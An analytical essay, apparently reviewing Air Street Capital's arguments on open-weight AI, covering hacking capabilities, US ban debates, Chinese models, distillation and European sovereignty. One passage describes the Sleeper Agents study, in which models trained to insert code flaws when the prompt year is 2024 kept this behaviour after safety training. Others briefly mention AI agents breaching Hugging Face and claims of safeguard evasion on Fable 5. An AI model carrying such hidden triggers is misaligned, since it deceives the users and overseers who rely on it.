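Benaich concludes that defenders need systems as capable as the attackers'. But the 2026 report asks closed developers to make defensive tools reliably available to customers, and predicts that American laboratories will launch such products within a year. It also acknowledges that open models with hacking skills strengthen attackers as well as defenders. In 2024 Air Street dismissed the backlash against open source as a "moral panic" and accused parts of the safety field of activism. The 2026 report treats dangerous capabilities as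 real and describes attacks in detail, but it doesn't withdraw the earlier argument or call for limits on open weights.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that crude refusals can hurt defenders. It is weaker evidence for unrestricted release, because a closed service that had verified Hugging Face in advance could also have helped. Still, a company under attack can use an open model without anyone's approval. Mishcon de Reya found that closed services also regularly refuse legitimate work in authorized security testing, but the firm favors tiered access with accountability over unrestricted local models.

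Whether defenders gain as much as attackers probably depends on the type of attack. A company that uses AI to find a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, although an attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed. Amodei worries more about biology, where an attack might move quickly while vaccines and other defenses take years. The case for holding back weights is therefore stronger for models with dangerous biological skills than for models that are good at hacking.

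In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that open-weight models are further behind closed ones in computer security than in general ability, where it estimates a gap of roughly four months. If closed developers give their best models to defenders first, defenders have about half a year to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. If the gap holds, then in early 2027 open-weight models could match the agents that broke into Hugging Face, or later if those agents ran on models that OpenAI hadn't yet released.

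A developer can also try to leave the dangerous skill out. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. General programming ability probably accounts for much of the remaining hacking skill, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model for ordinary customers. A determined user might also train some of the missing skill back in.

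Air Street's strongest evidence from 2024, that models offered little beyond what a search engine could, is now much less convincing for computer security. By Mishcon de Reya's standard, the case for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking. Mishcon de Reya also says that how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous skills matters more than whether its weights are open.

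### Washington's debate over a ban

These arguments became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models. Parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

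Two days later, technology companies published a letter urging the government not to ban open weights. Nvidia's early copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. Microsoft's later copy, published under the same title (2026), has more than 250, including Google and OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and can't easily trace modified versions. They answer that defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Much of this resembles Air Street's 2024 essay, but the letter's admission of "real and distinct risks" goes further.

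OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but avoided directly opposing a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A company can also support open weights in general and still want limits on the most dangerous models.

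Anthropic became the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but rejected its assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle the matter. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American start-ups warned that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business.

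Air Street didn't sign the letter. Black Forest Labs, Crusoe, Lambda and Poolside, in which the firm or Benaich has invested, did sign it, but that doesn't show what Benaich thinks of the letter or of a ban.

Mozilla noted in September that the US government had declined to ban Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October, the government also hadn't put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response that combines limits on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation and support for American open models.

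### Can one country restrict open weights?

An American ban on using Chinese models would leave them available to everyone outside the law's reach, including criminals. If the US banned American releases instead, Chinese models would be the main alternative. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* suggests that sanctioning Moonshot by putting it on the Entity List would discourage American customers and hurt its business. That might change what Moonshot releases next, but people who have already downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it.

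In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these goals. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons made with AI, since they would endanger China too.

Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, a point Benaich made about business rather than safety. An agreement between the governments that oversee those organizations could therefore stop most dangerous releases, at least until training became cheaper. Without such an agreement, developers' restraint is voluntary. Moonshot chose to filter its training data, but a competitor could release an equally strong model without filtering.

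## Llama, Mistral, Chinese models and Europe's dependence

When Air Street began campaigning for open weights, Meta, an American company, released the leading open models, but by 2026 the leading ones were Chinese. Air Street has reported this shift in its annual report and a monthly newsletter. The shift is awkward for the firm's argument because European companies that want the best open models now have to get them from China.

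### From Llama to Qwen

Benaich (2023), in *State of AI Report 2023*, ranked OpenAI's closed GPT-4 ahead of every other language model and credited Meta's Llama with helping to start an open ecosystem. In the 2024 edition, Air Street judged that Meta had nearly closed the gap. But OpenAI had just moved ahead again with o1, which uses more computation on each question to improve its answers.

In the same edition, Air Street predicted that an open alternative would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year. DeepSeek-R1 clearly fulfilled the prediction in January 2025 by beating o1 on two mathematics tests and one programming test. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the State of AI Report page where Air Street grades its forecasts, lists this as a hit.

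In Fortune in June 2025, Benaich recalled that people had hailed the French company Mistral as a breakthrough for European independence. He said more efficient Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, had since overtaken it.

Meta lost its lead too. Air Street Press (2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen, once called a "Llama rip-off", accounted for 40% of new fine-tunes on Hugging Face. That figure measures which models developers modify, not how good the models are or how many products run on them. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) still put OpenAI narrowly ahead of the Chinese developers on quality.

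USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, traces the difference to national strategy. The leading American labs have bet on computing power. China, which has less access to advanced chips but steady government support, has concentrated on open development and rapid deployment.

### How close the Chinese models are

Benaich has sometimes been too enthusiastic in his newsletter, also called *State of AI*. In the February 2026 issue, he passed on claims that DeepSeek's next model, V4, would have a trillion parameters and run on two RTX 4090 gaming graphics cards. Two of these cards have 48 gigabytes of memory between them, while a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so nearly all of the model would have to sit in slower memory. Benaich also expected V4 that month, but DeepSeek released it in April.

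In the April issue of *State of AI*, Benaich wrote that open-source AI was "increasingly synonymous with Chinese AI". One example was GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu had trained on Huawei chips rather than Nvidia's. Rankings by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, support his claim. At the end of April, all of its top ten open-weight models came from laboratories based in China.

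The May issue of *State of AI* covers four Chinese releases within 12 days: GLM-5.1, MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4. Benaich put them at roughly the same level in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming task over many steps. In its own documentation, DeepSeek rated its best version of V4 equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. "Both are true", Benaich wrote, because the two evaluators measured different things. He concluded that the old estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag in agentic coding was no longer defensible.

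The coding results only partly support him. Three of the four models scored between 56% and 59% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The April issue listed scores of 53.4% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched in February, and 77.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. The three Chinese models had therefore passed Opus 4.6 but trailed Mythos Preview by about 20 points. On TerminalBench Hard, another test of agentic coding, Artificial Analysis gave the leading open models 43% to 46% and GPT-5.5, which customers could already use, 61%. Benaich also left out CAISI's finding that the gap was growing over time, which Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*.

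Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Before the weights came out on July 27, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis' benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. CAISI used different benchmarks, so its eight-month figure isn't directly comparable with Raschka's three.

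### Did they copy Claude?

Some of this progress may have come from closed models. The April newsletter reports Anthropic's evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Benaich attributed the accusation to Anthropic there, but in the notes to the podcast version he called the practice "industrial-scale IP theft" without attribution. Opening fraudulent accounts plainly breaks Anthropic's terms, but it is less clear that training on a model's answers infringes anyone's intellectual property.

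Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that such attacks undermine export controls, because Chinese laboratories can use them to close a gap that chip controls are meant to preserve. Anthropic adds that releasing a distilled model's weights spreads its abilities beyond any government's control. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June 2026 of the "largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic's models.

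Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests thinking of distillation as one kind of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 28.5 trillion in GLM-5's initial training. But a model can learn far more per token from a strong model's worked answers than from ordinary web text, so the small volume doesn't show how much the copying helped.

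The answer matters for Air Street's case on competition. If Chinese developers need closed models to copy, they can push prices down but will always be following, and they would fall behind if American companies learned to block them. Kimi K3 suggests they do more than copy. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

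### Grading the predictions

Air Street made ten predictions in October 2025 and graded two as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. Both hits involved open models.

The first prediction was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, "e.g. LMArena/Artificial Analysis". Air Street judged it correct because Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's web development ranking, though it acknowledged that K3 led on only one kind of task. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 only tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The grade is generous but fits the prediction's wording. The forecast wasn't daring, either. DeepLearning.AI's review, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, had said that most of that year's predictions seemed like "matters of course".

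The second hit is harder to defend. Air Street had predicted that a major AI laboratory would lean "back into open-sourcing frontier models to win over the current US administration". In *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, Air Street said the strong version of a hit would require a major frontier laboratory to release, or commit to releasing, an open-weight model at or near the frontier, and to explicitly present the decision as a matter of American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national strategy. The firm ruled out OpenAI's gpt-oss because it came out before the prediction and was a tier below the frontier.

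The October 2026 scorecard bases the hit on models from Poolside and Nvidia, a promise from a start-up called Reflection, and large laboratories' support in Washington for open weights.

- **Nvidia** comes closest, since it championed the July letter on open weights and American leadership. But its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' index, where Counterpoint Research puts the unofficial threshold for a frontier model at 50. Only Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 passed it among open models. Nvidia also had a commercial motive: Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes Nemotron as a bet that customizable AI will sell more chips.
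- **Poolside** released the weights of two models, Laguna M.1 and S 2.1. The scorecard gives no evidence that either was near the frontier or that Poolside released them to please the administration. It also doesn't mention Air Street's stake in the company, which Benaich disclosed in the December 2025 issue of *State of AI*.
- **Reflection** was already calling itself America's open frontier laboratory when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, the month of the prediction. Air Street Capital's essay was still waiting for its first releases.

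Signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than giving away a model. In the week the letter circulated, the AI newsletter Latent Space (2026) joked that only people at Moonshot were likely to release open weights. By Air Street's own test, the prediction deserved a grade of "partial" at most.

### Two essays on European independence

Benaich argued in Fortune in June 2025 that a national AI model gives a country only symbolic independence. Newer models replace each set of weights within months, while chips, data pipelines and skilled workers remain important. A French laboratory can keep its weights in a French data center, but the center still runs on American hardware and software. Benaich therefore urged governments to invest in expert data, security, open-source engineering tools and "good enough" alternatives to Nvidia's chips. He described a digital colonialism in which foreign suppliers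 make countries dependent on them rather than deny them access.

A year later, in June 2026, the US government did deny them access. Four days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from that model and a second one, Mythos 5. Officials acted on a claim that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help with hacking. Anthropic disputed the claim as narrow and unproven. To comply with the order, it suspended both models for everyone, and on July 1 it announced that it had restored access, as Benaich recounts in the 2026 launch essay.

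The order probably did little practical damage, since few hospitals or banks can have come to depend on Fable in four days. But a similar order could one day cut off a model they have used for years. Air Street Press argued in *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* that Europe needs a credible model of its own, "good enough that being cut off is survivable rather than catastrophic". Benaich wants Europe to have an alternative when it negotiates, though he doesn't expect Europe to match the best American models.

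Benaich changed his position between 2025, when he told countries to think "in ecosystems, not hero models", and 2026, when he asked Europe for a model. The Fable order was a good reason to change, because it showed that Washington would use a power that had seemed mostly theoretical. In both years, however, he wrote that owning a data center doesn't give a country control over what runs inside it, and he didn't think Europe could do without foreign technology altogether.

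The 2025 objections still apply to the 2026 proposal. A European model would also go out of date within months. Benaich accepts this in the 2026 launch essay, writing that a credible alternative needs sustained spending on researchers, computing, energy and successive generations of models. The European Union's first contribution to its planned "gigafactories", large computing centers for AI, is €1 billion, while four American companies expect to invest about $733 billion this year. Benaich cautions that these are different measures. The model would probably also run on Nvidia chips, and the June essay drops the earlier call for alternatives to them. The essay's proposals for governments to buy more AI and for companies to build their own would also help the European start-ups that Air Street funds.

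Benaich questions some projects marketed as sovereign. When Canada's Cohere announced a merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which both governments endorsed, he wrote in the May newsletter that nobody had yet tested whether the label had strategic substance.

### Are Chinese weights a "thornier" dependency?

In the June essay, Benaich rejected open weights as an answer to the Fable problem, even though nobody can switch off a downloaded model. He wrote that open alternatives were "either Chinese or not at the frontier", and that building European infrastructure on Chinese weights "trades one dependency for a thornier one". He doesn't explain why it is thornier, but four kinds of dependence could remain.

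Europe's most serious dependence is on future versions of Chinese models. Moonshot could stop publishing weights, or Beijing could tell it to. China's government already intervened in the industry in April, when it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the start-up Manus. European users could keep running Kimi K3, but it would gradually fall behind newer models. How much that matters depends on the job. A model that screens bank transactions for fraud may remain useful for years if its owner keeps fine-tuning it, whereas one that defends a network against newer AI models could become inadequate within months. Benaich thinks AI systems are starting to improve themselves, which would make any existing version lose value faster.

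Restrictive licenses are a smaller problem, and they aren't specific to Chinese models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Kimi K3's license requires companies above a financial threshold to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. But Zhipu released GLM-5.1 under the permissive MIT license, and Meta's license for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 withheld rights from people and companies based in the European Union.

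Security is harder to judge. A bank that runs Kimi on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to China. But a developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain trigger appears in its input, and ordinary tests would probably miss this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. A defense ministry could worry about this risk even without evidence that a Chinese developer has done it.

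Europe also depends on chips, which are mostly American. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimates that running the most capable version of K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars. A large company or government can afford that far more easily than training a frontier model. Washington could block further chip sales to Europe, but installed chips would keep working. A European model would have the same dependence on American chips.

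"Thornier" is therefore a fair description of dependence on Chinese models for a defense ministry, and perhaps for anyone planning a decade ahead, but it is wrong about the danger that prompted the essay, a sudden loss of access. An American order can cut off a closed American model overnight, while Beijing has no comparable way to disable weights on a server in Frankfurt. Europeans lost Fable 5 in June, and by the end of July they could download Kimi K3, which had beaten it on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard. An American open model would avoid the Chinese dependency, and Washington couldn't recall it either, but Nemotron 3 Ultra, the American open model closest to the frontier that July, still fell well short of it.

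Those who want Europe to build on open models can cite these facts. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), a report from a British group that promotes open technology, calls openness a strategic capability and no longer just a technical choice. On this view, Europe could take the best available weights, fine-tune them for its own hospitals and ministries, and spend its limited money on computing and engineers instead of catching up from scratch. Benaich's emphasis on open-source engineering in his 2025 article broadly fits this view. But Europe would still rely on others to train each new generation of models. A sensible compromise would be to keep downloaded models ready as a backup now while learning to train their successors. This would meet most of Benaich's own test without waiting for a European laboratory to catch up.

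### What the AI Act exempts

Europe also sets rules for the models it imports. The EU's AI Act relieves developers of some duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data.

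Open models lose their relief from documentation when they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the usual estimate. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, whether or not they publish the weights. Some of these duties fit open models badly, since a developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.

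In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licenses from the AI Act's open-source exemption if they restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial terms. Llama's license therefore doesn't qualify, and Kimi K3's probably doesn't either. A company that sells a system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, has to meet the Act's rules for that use even if all of the system's code and weights are public.

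In its February 2024 essay, Air Street Press claimed that Europe had "narrowly averted" disaster for open source. The EU did come close to stricter rules. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft set requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, and explicitly applied them to models released under open-source licenses. Developers would have had to manage risks, write documentation and register their models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models that November, and the December compromise included the open-source exemption.

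But "disaster" is too strong. The Parliament's draft would have burdened universities and small developers, perhaps enough to stop some releases, but it wouldn't have banned open weights. The compromise left most of the burden on the largest models, and developers have kept publishing large models since these duties took effect in August 2025. The clearest loss for Europeans came earlier, when Meta withheld the image-reading Llama models and blamed unpredictable European regulation.
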